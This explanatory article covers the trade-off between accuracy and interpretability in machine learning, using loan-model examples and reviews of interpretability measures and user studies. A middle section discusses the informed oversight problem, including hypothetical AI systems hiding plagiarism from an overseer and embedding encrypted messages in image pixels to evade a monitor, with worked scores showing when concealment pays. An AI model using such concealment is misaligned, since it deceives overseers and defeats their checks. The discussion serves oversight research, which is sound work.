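# Choosing a Point on the Pareto Frontier Between Accuracy and Interpretability in Machine Learning

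## Accuracy, interpretability and the Pareto frontier

A machine learning model is a program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. A bank, for example, might use records of past loans to build a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. The operator, the person or organisation that runs such a system and answers for its use, usually wants its predictions to be as accurate as possible and also understandable to people. These goals sometimes conflict. A very large model may predict better than a small one, but people can read only the small one, so the operator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much understanding. The Pareto frontier, a concept from economics and engineering, is the set of options worth considering in that decision.

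An operator might accept some loss of accuracy because a readable model is easier to troubleshoot, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). A readable model also lets an applicant whom the bank refuses see what to contest. For highly capable AI systems, the need for oversight is another reason, and it brought the question into AI safety through a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor and three colleagues. Richard Mallah restated that proposal a year later as a choice on the frontier.

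### Accuracy

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's predictions match the truth on data not used to train it. For yes-or-no predictions, it is usually the share of cases the model gets right. The error rate is the share it gets wrong, so a model with 85% accuracy has a 15% error rate. For a quantity such as a house price, accuracy is measured by some average of the distance between the predicted and actual prices.

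Accuracy is measured on unseen data because a model can score well on its training data without predicting new cases well. A program that only stored past loans and their outcomes would make no mistakes on those loans, but it could not predict whether a new applicant would repay.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, write the quantity of interest as the generalisation error of a model f:

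GE(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

x stands for the known facts about a case (its features), y for the true answer and f(x) for the model's prediction. L is a loss function, which measures the gap between prediction and truth, and E is the average over all cases that might come up. If L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate.

Analysts can't test a model on every possible case, so they estimate its accuracy, often by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test set, then average the five results.

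An estimate of this kind holds only for cases that resemble the data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so the asthma rule would also have held in further records from the same source. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

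### Interpretability

Interpretability is harder to define than accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. When choosing between models, it helps to include a purpose in the definition, so that interpretability means how well a person can understand a model, or a particular output, for that purpose. A doctor at the bedside has perhaps a minute for an explanation, while a scientist studying a large data set may have days, so a model that suits the scientist can be useless to the doctor.

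Interpretability can apply to a whole model or to a particular output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale et al., 2018) defines global interpretability as a person's ability to understand the whole logic of a model and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Local interpretability means being able to understand the reasons for one decision. Someone checking a lending model for bias needs global interpretability, while an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down needs only local interpretability.

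A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions that ends in predictions, shows the difference well. A very small tree for loans might first check whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. If not, it predicts repayment. If so, it checks whether the applicant's debts exceed half of yearly income, and predicts default if they do and repayment if they don't.

The leaves of the tree are the points where the questions end and the tree gives a prediction. This tree has three. Every applicant ends up in exactly one leaf, and the path to it from the top of the tree (its root) is an if-then rule. For example, if an applicant has missed a payment and has debts above half of income, the tree predicts default. A tree with three leaves is therefore three rules, which a loan officer can learn in a minute. The number of leaves also determines the number of questions, since a tree of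 yes-or-no questions always has one fewer question than it has leaves.

As a decision tree grows, it can become too large to understand as a whole while each prediction remains easy to follow. Lipton points out that the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. A full tree that is ten yes-or-no questions deep has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Anyone can follow ten questions about one applicant, but nobody is going to keep 1,024 rules in mind or notice that two of them treat similar people differently. Lipton concludes that trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

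Today's large neural networks are not compact, though. A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of multiplications and additions, using numbers (weights, or parameters) learned in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active each time it runs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The active parameters are roughly comparable to a single path through a decision tree. At one parameter per second, a person would need about 3,300 years to look at those used in one run, and almost 89,000 years to look at all of them.

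Even a patient reader couldn't understand a neural network by reading its weights. Unlike a question in a decision tree, a single weight usually has no meaning that anyone can state. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

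Researchers call a model like this a black box because a person cannot follow its workings. Rudin and colleagues also apply the term to models that their owners keep secret, whatever their size or form, so the three-leaf loan tree would be a black box to every applicant if the bank refused to publish it. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly.

### Pareto dominance and the frontier

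If one model makes fewer mistakes than another and is also simpler, nobody who cares only about accuracy and simplicity has a reason to prefer the other. This is an example of Pareto dominance, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

To write this down, Schneider and colleagues treat each objective as a cost, so that lower is always better. Let c₁(f) be the error of model f, and let c₂(f) be some measure of how hard it is to understand. Further costs can follow in the same way. Then f dominates g if and only if

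cᵢ(f) ≤ cᵢ(g) for every i, and cⱼ(f) < cⱼ(g) for at least one j.

If f has lower error and g is simpler, neither dominates the other. Two models with the same error and complexity don't dominate each other either, because dominance requires a strict improvement in at least one of the two.

The Pareto frontier is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. With M for the set of available models,

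frontier(M) = { f in M : no g in M dominates f }.

Schneider and colleagues use "Pareto front" only for the objective values of these models, which are the points one would plot on a chart. The term usually refers to both the models and the points.

Suppose the bank's analyst has trained seven decision trees on the same loan records. The analyst measures each tree's error on unseen applicants and its number of leaves, one of several competing measures of interpretability. The figures are invented.

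| Tree | Leaves | Error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | none |
| B | 5 | 15% | none |
| C | 8 | 16% | B |
| D | 9 | 14% | none |
| E | 12 | 12% | none |
| F | 40 | 11% | none |
| G | 60 | 11% | F |

B dominates C because it has three fewer leaves and an error one percentage point lower. F dominates G because it has the same error and 20 fewer leaves. In every other pair, the tree with fewer leaves has the higher error, so the frontier is A, B, D, E and F.

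If the bank currently uses C or G, it can improve its model at no cost. Moving from G to F makes the model easier to read and leaves the error where it was. Moving from C to B improves both. An operator in this position doesn't yet face a trade-off at all, and should get onto the frontier before arguing about what accuracy is worth. (With real data there is a complication, because error figures are estimates. On a test set of 1,000 applicants, an error of 15% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point gap like the one between B and C could be luck. The example treats all the figures as exact.)

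Once the bank is on the frontier, it can't use dominance to choose between the remaining points. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the points on a frontier as the ones a designer would actually pick from, but picking one requires a judgement about what matters, which the definition doesn't include. Going from A to B adds three leaves and removes 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, while going from E to F adds 28 leaves and removes ten. A bank whose staff must explain each refusal face to face could reasonably stop at B, and one that loses a great deal of money on every bad loan might want F. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that even when people have fully specified two competing objectives, they may have to settle the trade-off case by case.

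The frontier also depends on which models the analyst has tried. If an eighth tree with 6 leaves and 13% error is added, it dominates both C and D, so D drops off the frontier even though D itself has not changed. If the new tree instead had 2 leaves and 11% error, it would dominate all seven others, and the frontier would shrink to a single point. Small frontiers do occur in practice. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) reports on collections of trees for several prediction tasks, including thrombosis and breast cancer. The frontiers held five trees on average and never more than nine, and in one case a single tree was best on both objectives. Those objectives were predictive power and stability, meaning how closely a tree resembles those trained on an earlier batch of data, so the result does not bear directly on interpretability.

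Changing the measure of interpretability can also change the frontier. Suppose the bank cares mostly about explaining single decisions, so it measures a tree's longest path from root to leaf instead of its number of leaves. A 12-leaf tree can be as shallow as four questions, and a lopsided 9-leaf tree can be as deep as eight. If E and D have those shapes, E now dominates D because its longest path is shorter and its error is lower.

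Leaf counts and path lengths apply to every tree but not to a neural network or a formula that adds up weighted features, so putting all these models on the same chart requires a measure that covers them all. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. They used tree size as a stand-in for interpretability among trees, and sparsity (having few parts, such as nonzero weights) among linear models. They found no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model, so they compared the methods mainly on how well they predicted.

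## The 2016 proposal for informative reports, and how it became a Pareto choice

The bank in the loan example eventually finds out whether its model was right, because borrowers either repay or default. Many tasks have no outcome like this to check, and the only measure of success is somebody's opinion of the result. In 2016 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, asked how to train a system when the person giving that opinion can't judge the result properly. They suggested the system should explain its actions even when the explanation lowers its score.

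### The informed oversight problem

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight open research problems. One of them, informed oversight, concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and comes to favour the ones that score well. When nobody can write a formula for the score, a person can supply it by rating the actions. The overseer, who could be a person or another AI system, judges the actions.

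This only works if the ratings are right. Taylor and colleagues argue that an overseer can be more capable than the system and still rate its work wrongly. They imagine a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human novels, and that is less intelligent than its overseer by many measures. The system could still copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple scheme, so that a text search finds no match. A person comparing the two books would easily notice the copying, but the overseer has only the new book and doesn't know which older one to compare it with. If the overseer rates the novel highly, training rewards the system for plagiarism.

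Jessica Taylor explained in a 2016 conference talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, that plagiarism can be easier to produce than to detect because the detector often has to search a larger pool of texts.

Another example from the 2016 paper is less realistic, but it shows that a more intelligent overseer might not help at all. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages in them for system C. A computer stores the colour of each pixel as binary numbers, and the last digit of each number barely affects how the picture looks. In a picture with no hidden message, those digits would be random. But A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which anyone can use, and write the result into those digits. Only C's private key can decrypt it. B doesn't have that key, and without it a well-encrypted message looks just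 like random digits, so B has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages, even if B is more intelligent than A.

*Informed oversight*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, puts the problem in general terms. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y to the overseer, and let B(y) be the reward the overseer gives it. A system that maximises B(y) will also do its best on U(y) if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to that system, which roughly means that the system can't predict the direction of the overseer's errors. The novel-writing system can predict it, because it has information the overseer lacks about where the text came from. It can therefore find novels for which B(y) is far above U(y).

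### Transparent models as a partial answer

An overseer who can't judge an action from the outside may do better by looking at how the system arrived at it. Taylor and colleagues therefore review the transparency methods available in 2016. Some describe a black-box model's behaviour without changing the model. For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explain a single classification by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, which shows a person the few features that mattered most. Other methods calculate how much each input influenced the output. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of these methods will scale to highly capable systems.

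Other models are designed to be readable. The review mentions short lists of rules that make medical predictions, and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some facts change the probability of others. Carmona and Riedel replaced a hard-to-read model with a Bayesian network that made similar judgements "without sacrificing too much accuracy". The 2016 paper gets no closer to describing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability than remarks like this, and it never mentions a Pareto frontier.

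The review also covers systems that take actions. In one experiment, a learning system showed its human trainer the actions it was most likely to take next, and training went faster. A later, similar attempt had mixed results.

Taylor and colleagues consider all this a good first step, but point out that none of it deals with a system capable enough to manipulate or get around its supervisors. They add that researchers don't yet know what sort of guarantee would justify trusting an overseer's judgement.

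### An action and a report

The paper's suggestion for further research comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described the informed oversight problem in a blog post that April. Christiano proposed training a system to produce two outputs, an action a and a report r that helps the overseer evaluate the action. For the novel-writing system, a is the novel, and r could be a list of books the novel refers to or copies from. The report should be as informative as possible, even when this prevents the action from scoring well, for example because the list reveals plagiarism.

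Taylor and colleagues describe the training goal in words, as a mixed objective that covers both how favourably the overseer evaluates the action and how informative the report is. One way to write it is as a weighted sum:

score = w × (rating of a given r) + (1 − w) × (informativeness of r given a)

The weight w ranges from 0 to 1, and the higher it is, the more the system is rewarded for pleasing the overseer rather than informing them. "Given r" means that the overseer reads the report before rating the novel, so a confession of plagiarism ruins the rating.

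Suppose the system has three options, each with a made-up score out of ten. It can copy a novel without disclosing it, copy a novel and disclose it, or write an original novel that is worse than the copied one and report on it honestly.

| Option | Rating | Informativeness | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent plagiarism | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Confessed plagiarism | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
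| Honest original | 6 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

The honest original scores 6w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 4w, and silent plagiarism scores 9w. Silent plagiarism therefore wins when w is above 10/13, or about 0.77, and the honest original wins below that. Confessed plagiarism never wins, because the honest original dominates it with an equally informative report and a better-rated novel.

The threshold depends on how well the system can write. If it can't produce an original novel worth reading, its real choice is between confessing to plagiarism and keeping quiet about it, and keeping quiet becomes the better option once w exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53. At w = 0.7, a system that writes well would therefore be honest, while one that writes badly would plagiarise without admitting it. An operator who had tested that weight only on the better writer would not expect the plagiarism.

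A very low w is also risky. Suppose the system can write either an excellent original novel that is slightly hard to explain, with marks of (8, 9), or a dull one that is easy to explain, with marks of (3, 10). The dull novel scores higher whenever w is below 1/6. William Saunders describes both kinds of failure in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, a response to Christiano's post. When a good explanation would lower the rating, the system will tend either to choose actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good, or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation.

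### Judging the report

The table's scores depend on the overseer being able to recognise an informative report. The silent plagiarist's report gets 0 and the honest author's gets 10, but both reports might consist of the same sentence, that the novel copies nothing. An overseer who can't detect plagiarism can't tell which report is true and has to give both the same mark, c. The honest original then scores 6w + c(1 − w) and silent plagiarism scores 9w + c(1 − w). Silent plagiarism therefore wins by 3w at every weight above zero, rather than only at weights above about 0.77.

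Confession is different, because the overseer can check it by opening the book that the report names. If c is 0, confessed plagiarism scores highest whenever w is below 0.53. An overseer who gives high marks only for revelations would therefore train the system to copy novels and admit it, and the system would not do best by writing its own novel at any weight. A version of this worry came up in the question session after Taylor's MIRI talk, when someone asked whether the report would suffer from the same problems as the story.

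A more detailed report might distinguish the honest author from the plagiarist, for example by listing the sources behind each chapter or including earlier drafts. But Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what form reports should take in general. A list of sources can expose plagiarism, but to expose messages hidden in the last digits of a picture, the report would have to explain how the system chose those digits. There may also be a third kind of offence that nobody has thought of. The paper leaves open what space of reports would be broad enough to let the overseer catch all three, and how to train a system on the mixed objective.

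Saunders has made two attempts at the problem. One of them, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, assumes that someone can describe a set of possible advice to the overseer, and that this set always contains at least one piece that would expose any concealment. This takes for granted an answer to much of what Taylor and colleagues had left open.

Saunders's proposal in *Generalizing Explanations* instead has the overseer rate each action before reading its report, but after reading all earlier reports, and reward a report only for new information. The first time the system copies a novel and explains its rewording scheme, it might get 9 for the novel and 10 for the report, which is better than any option in the table. The second time, the overseer knows what to look for, so the novel gets 0. The report also gets 0 because it contains nothing new, and an original novel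 rated 6 now scores higher. Each novel counts as a separate episode, so the system gains nothing by doing badly on one to do better on the next.

This works only if each report helps the overseer recognise a whole class of tricks, such as a rewording scheme, rather than just one copied book. Saunders lists several weaknesses. The system receives a high reward only once for each type of explanation, which makes explaining harder to learn. It may also be able to use a trick long before it can explain it, and until then the overseer can't know that anything is wrong. If a trick has no explanation that generalises, the method doesn't help.

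According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in 2025 to report on themselves by writing a separate confession after the main answer. The models were rewarded for honesty in the confession, regardless of how well they did the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. In the novel example, the system could confess and still keep its 9, so it would have no reason to hide the copying but would still have a reason to copy.

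*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't make the main answers worse. OpenAI's method uses the same weights for both the answer and the confession, which means that training for honesty could in theory reduce performance on the task.

### Mallah's restatement

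The phrase "Pareto frontier" entered the discussion in January 2017, when Richard Mallah completed the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey of research topics for a conference on beneficial AI. Taylor and Christiano were among those who gave feedback on it. Under the heading "Report Sufficiency", Mallah asks how much a system should tell a human to inform them adequately without overwhelming them. He credits Christiano with the question of when to produce a maximally informative report even if this makes decisions less accurate or reliable. He then suggests, citing Taylor and colleagues but in his own words, that an agent could vary its position "on the pareto frontier between accuracy and interpretability".

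The change of wording also changed the problem, because the 2016 paper is about the overseer's rating of an action, which isn't the same as accuracy. The conflict in the plagiarism example exists only because the overseer is missing information. If the overseer of the novel-writing system knew everything, both plagiarised novels would get a rating of 0. The three options would then be (0, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 10), and the honest original would dominate the other two, so the frontier would be a single point.

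Mallah's version describes a conflict that could remain even if the overseer had perfect information about results. Imagine that a hospital can choose between two systems for recommending treatments. One picks the right treatment for 90 patients in 100, for reasons that no doctor can follow. The other is right for 85 and gives reasons that a doctor can check. Both are on the frontier. (Even here the readable system may do better in use. If doctors catch six of its 15 mistakes and never overrule a correct choice, 91 patients get the right treatment.)

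Mallah proposes two kinds of adjustment. First, a system could log and report more when a situation is unusually salient, risky or uncertain. This takes more storage and more of the reader's time, but it doesn't have to affect the decision. Mallah notes that getting the length right matters less when the report is interactive, such as a dialogue, because people can ask for more detail as long as the system has logged it. The second adjustment, moving along the frontier, is more drastic because the system would make a different and perhaps less accurate decision in order to be understood.

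Mallah is clear that reporting should increase with risk. He says only that the position on the frontier could depend on similar factors and on "operator expectations", and he doesn't specify a rule. It seems natural to want more interpretability when the stakes are high, but mistakes also do more harm then, which is a reason to want more accuracy. Researchers have since developed methods that vary the point on the frontier from case to case.

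He has the agent itself make the adjustment, which fits badly with the problem the 2016 paper set out to solve. A system that scores best by plagiarising without disclosing it also scores best by treating its novel as a routine case that needs little explanation. An operator worried about concealment would want to set the rule in advance or have something other than the system assess the risk.

### Two readings of "operator expectations"

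Mallah doesn't define "operator expectations", and the phrase could mean two different things. One is how much explanation the operator expects. A bank's compliance department may want a page of reasons for every refused loan, while someone choosing a film is happy with none. The context supports this reading, because Mallah is discussing how much to report and says that the best level of detail will probably vary by application.

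It might instead refer to the behaviour the operator expects, so that surprising actions need more explanation. Suppose a loan officer is sure that the system will refuse an applicant with several missed payments, but it approves the loan. The officer will want to know much more about this decision than about an expected refusal. This reading also has some support, since surprise, like salience, risk and uncertainty, describes the situation or the decision.

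An operator can set the amount of explanation in advance, and the system only has to follow that setting. To respond to surprise, the system has to estimate what the operator would have predicted, and that estimate may be wrong.

Having a system explain only its surprising actions is also a poor way to detect hidden misbehaviour. The overseer of the novel-writing system expects a good new novel and seems to get one, so the system would explain little about a plagiarised book. An operator who expected a list of sources with every novel would at least receive a list, although somebody would still have to check whether it was complete.

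## How interpretability is measured

Interpretability has no standard measure comparable to error rate, which will be the same for any two analysts who test a loan model on the same applicants. Leaf count and path length already gave different frontiers for the loan trees, and both describe only the tree. An analyst could instead test whether people can predict the tree's output, or whether loan officers make better decisions with its help.

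Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of interpretability by how closely they resemble real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests the model in a real task, such as doctors using it to make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that volunteers without medical training can do, which makes it less expensive. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal proxy, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. For example, somebody should have shown that people understand smaller trees better before an analyst claims that removing leaves made a tree more interpretable.

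*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues that once a user has settled on premises about what makes a model interpretable, how far a model meets them can be determined mathematically, without a user study. Choosing the premises and presenting the model still depend on the user. I think formal measures and user studies are compatible in the case of the loan trees, because anyone can count the leaves, but finding out whether leaf count is the right measure requires loan officers.

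### Counting parts

The easiest measures to compute count the features a model uses, the rules in a list, the leaves of a tree, or the nonzero coefficients in a formula. But Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that readers group information into chunks, and that experts chunk it differently from other people. A clinician may take "neurological disorder" as one idea where a patient sees a list of unfamiliar diseases, so the same count can require different amounts of effort from different readers.

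Lipton distinguishes three properties that people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, coefficient and calculation makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a single solution.

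Counts are a fair guide to simulatability, since a formula with three coefficients takes less time to work through than one with 300. Billa and colleagues limit the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable. But a model with a low count can still fail to be decomposable. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk whose vaccination coefficient can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Dropping those features would make the model sparser but could lead a reader to think that vaccination causes flu.

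### Adding up the steps

Two models of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to explain. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) compares two decision trees that distinguish two species of iris by their petals. Each tree has three questions and misclassifies two of 50 flowers. One is fairly accurate after its first question, while the other makes many mistakes until the later questions. The tree that is accurate early would be easier to explain one question at a time.

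Their measure turns this idea into a number. It starts from the simplest available model, such as a tree with no questions or a formula whose coefficients are all zero. A step is a small change, such as adding a question or changing one coefficient. A path is a sequence of models m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, each one step from the last, that ends at the model m someone wants to explain. With c for a model's error, the interpretability loss of m is

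L(m) = the minimum, over all paths to m, of γ·c(m₁) + γ²·c(m₂) + … + γⁿ·c(mₙ)

A lower loss means a more interpretable model, and a model that no path reaches has infinite loss. Each step on a path adds to the loss the error of the model it produces, multiplied by a power of γ, a positive number that the user chooses. At γ = 1, all steps count equally. The better iris tree then has a loss of 9, because the three trees along its path make nine mistakes in total. Later steps count progressively less if γ is below 1 and progressively more if it is above 1. For any γ, lowering the error at one step without raising it at another can't make a path worse, and neither can removing the last step.

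The worked example estimates a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The most accurate linear formula is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The formula with both coefficients has a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 2.04 for the starting formula, in which both are zero. The error at the intermediate step depends heavily on which coefficient is introduced first. Height alone, with its coefficient of 2.12, gives an error of 1.13. Weight alone, with its coefficient of −0.94, implies that heavier children are younger, and the error rises from 2.04 to 4.74.

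A third path sets the height coefficient to 1.70, adds weight, and then corrects the height coefficient to 2.12. A greedy path makes whichever change lowers the error most at each step. After two steps it reaches a different formula with an error of 0.39. The losses below follow from the definition and the paper's rounded errors.

| Path | Error after each step | Loss at γ = 0.5 | Loss at γ = 1 | Loss at γ = 10 |
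|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, height | 4.74, 0.25 | 2.43 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Height, weight, height again | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 299.0 |
| Greedy, two steps | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

At γ = 1 the three-step path to the full formula scores better than both two-step paths because its intermediate formulas are more accurate. Once γ exceeds about 1.15, the extra step adds more to the total than this accuracy removes. At γ = 10 the third step alone adds 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so only very short paths score well. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that as γ grows without limit, the measure always favours the model that needs fewer steps and breaks ties by lower error. For linear formulas the number of steps needed is the number of nonzero coefficients, so the measure reduces to sparsity. As γ approaches zero, the first step outweighs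 all later steps and the measure favours greedy paths.

The frontier between error and interpretability loss changes with γ. At γ = 10, it has three almost separate parts, for formulas with zero, one and two coefficients, whose errors are 2.04, 0.42 and roughly 0.25. At γ = 1, it still includes one formula with no steps and one with a single step, but also infinitely many two-step formulas, which differ in how much accuracy they give up at the first step to gain it at the second. At γ = 0.5, the frontier favours formulas built up through many small improvements.

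Changing γ can take a formula off the frontier even when the data and the formulas stay the same. At γ = 1, the greedy formula has a higher error than the full formula (0.39 against 0.25) but a lower loss (0.81 against 1.28), so neither dominates the other. At γ = 10, the full formula has both the lower error and the lower loss, so the greedy formula is no longer on the frontier.

The companion paper *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) notes that practitioners sometimes prefer a deeper tree because they can explain and justify it more convincingly. A measure that scores the whole path might capture this preference, which a leaf count cannot do. But a small γ can favor a path that few people would prefer to read. At γ = 0.5, a path of 1,000 steps with an error of 0.4 after each has a total loss of about 0.4, less than the 0.63 for introducing height and then weight. An analyst can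 also compute the loss without showing anyone a model, so by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard it is still a stand-in that needs testing on people.

### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers can test simulatability directly by giving people an input, and perhaps an explanation, and asking them to predict the model's output, even if they believe that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. They also describe a counterfactual version, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, which is closer to what a refused loan applicant wants to know.

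Researchers have no standard way of scoring such tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that an earlier study measured the distance between people's estimates and a linear model's output, whereas its own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A person whose estimates are always slightly off scores well when distance is measured but could score badly when correct answers are counted.

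Testing how well people predict a model's decisions can reveal explanations that do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict the decisions of image classifiers, some with explanations and some without. A control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each image, which contained no information about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. A measure based only on an explanation's brevity or clarity would not detect this harm.

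Because experiments with people are expensive, some researchers now use language models as test subjects. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a description of the task, a general explanation of a classifier, and examples with the classifier's predictions. The language model then predicts the classifier's output on new examples, and the share it predicts correctly is the simulatability score.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models asked to predict a classifier's outputs mostly solved the classification task themselves. The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. With only the task description and class names, the simulators scored above 0.7 on several data sets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there without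 seeing any of its predictions. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four language models and lowered the score of the fourth. A high score may therefore reflect the simulator's knowledge of the task more than the explanation.

### Decisions made with the model's help

Being able to predict a model's output is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether it does in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total.

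In the first experiment, 1,250 participants recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also had help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to be almost equally accurate and give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the test, so any difference between the four groups came from how the model looked.

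For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with visible coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. The average error of these guesses differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. But on the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with visible coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients followed theirs. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model itself, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

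The test ended with two unusual apartments that the models overpriced. One, invented for the test, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models priced it at $1.5 million because they added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't, and those with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. The invented apartment has no true price, but it was surely worth less than the models predicted. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The groups' estimates for it differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but people who saw the coefficients were less accurate.

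A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients didn't make people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people in the first two experiments, while people in the third had already looked closely at each apartment and were less likely to overlook three bathrooms. People in the first two experiments may also have stayed close to their own guess of the model's price, which was too high if they understood the model well.

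The fourth experiment tested the distraction theory on 800 people by leaving out the guessing step and showing half of them a warning about unusual apartments. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the mistakes less, but this difference disappeared when the warning was shown. An operator could therefore keep the clear model and add a warning for unusual combinations of features that a program can detect, though this would not cover mistakes on ordinary-looking cases.

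The participants were laypeople doing a short task with linear models, so doctors or loan officers who use a model every day might behave differently. People with the two-feature model also knew six facts that it did not use, which may have given them a reason to depart from its predictions.

Newer studies have found partly similar results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecasting demand for bikes had a mean error of 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box. The difference was not statistically significant, although error was lower with the transparent model regardless of how much people could adjust the forecasts. The freedom to adjust forecasts made a larger difference. Mean error was 128.3 for people who couldn't change the forecasts and 100.0 for those who could use them as they liked.

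*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is more favourable to readable models. It studied concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people can name and then use those concepts to make the final prediction. Participants could correct a concept and see what changed. They made fewer corrections over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or had lost interest. But they corrected an inaccurate model more often, and laypeople kept correcting when the concepts were wrong, so loss of interest can't be the whole explanation. The results may differ from those of the apartment experiments partly because participants in those experiments could see the model's coefficients but not change them. Still, the number of corrections is only indirect evidence of understanding, and participants reported giving the model's predictions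 little weight.

### Short explanations that hide the answer

Once a measure becomes a training target, a system can score well on it without becoming any easier to understand. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrate this for a method that explains a prediction by selecting the features that matter. One neural network, the selector, receives the whole input and chooses a few features. Another, the predictor, receives only those features and makes the prediction. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the number of selected features low, so the selected features look like a short explanation that contains everything the prediction needs.

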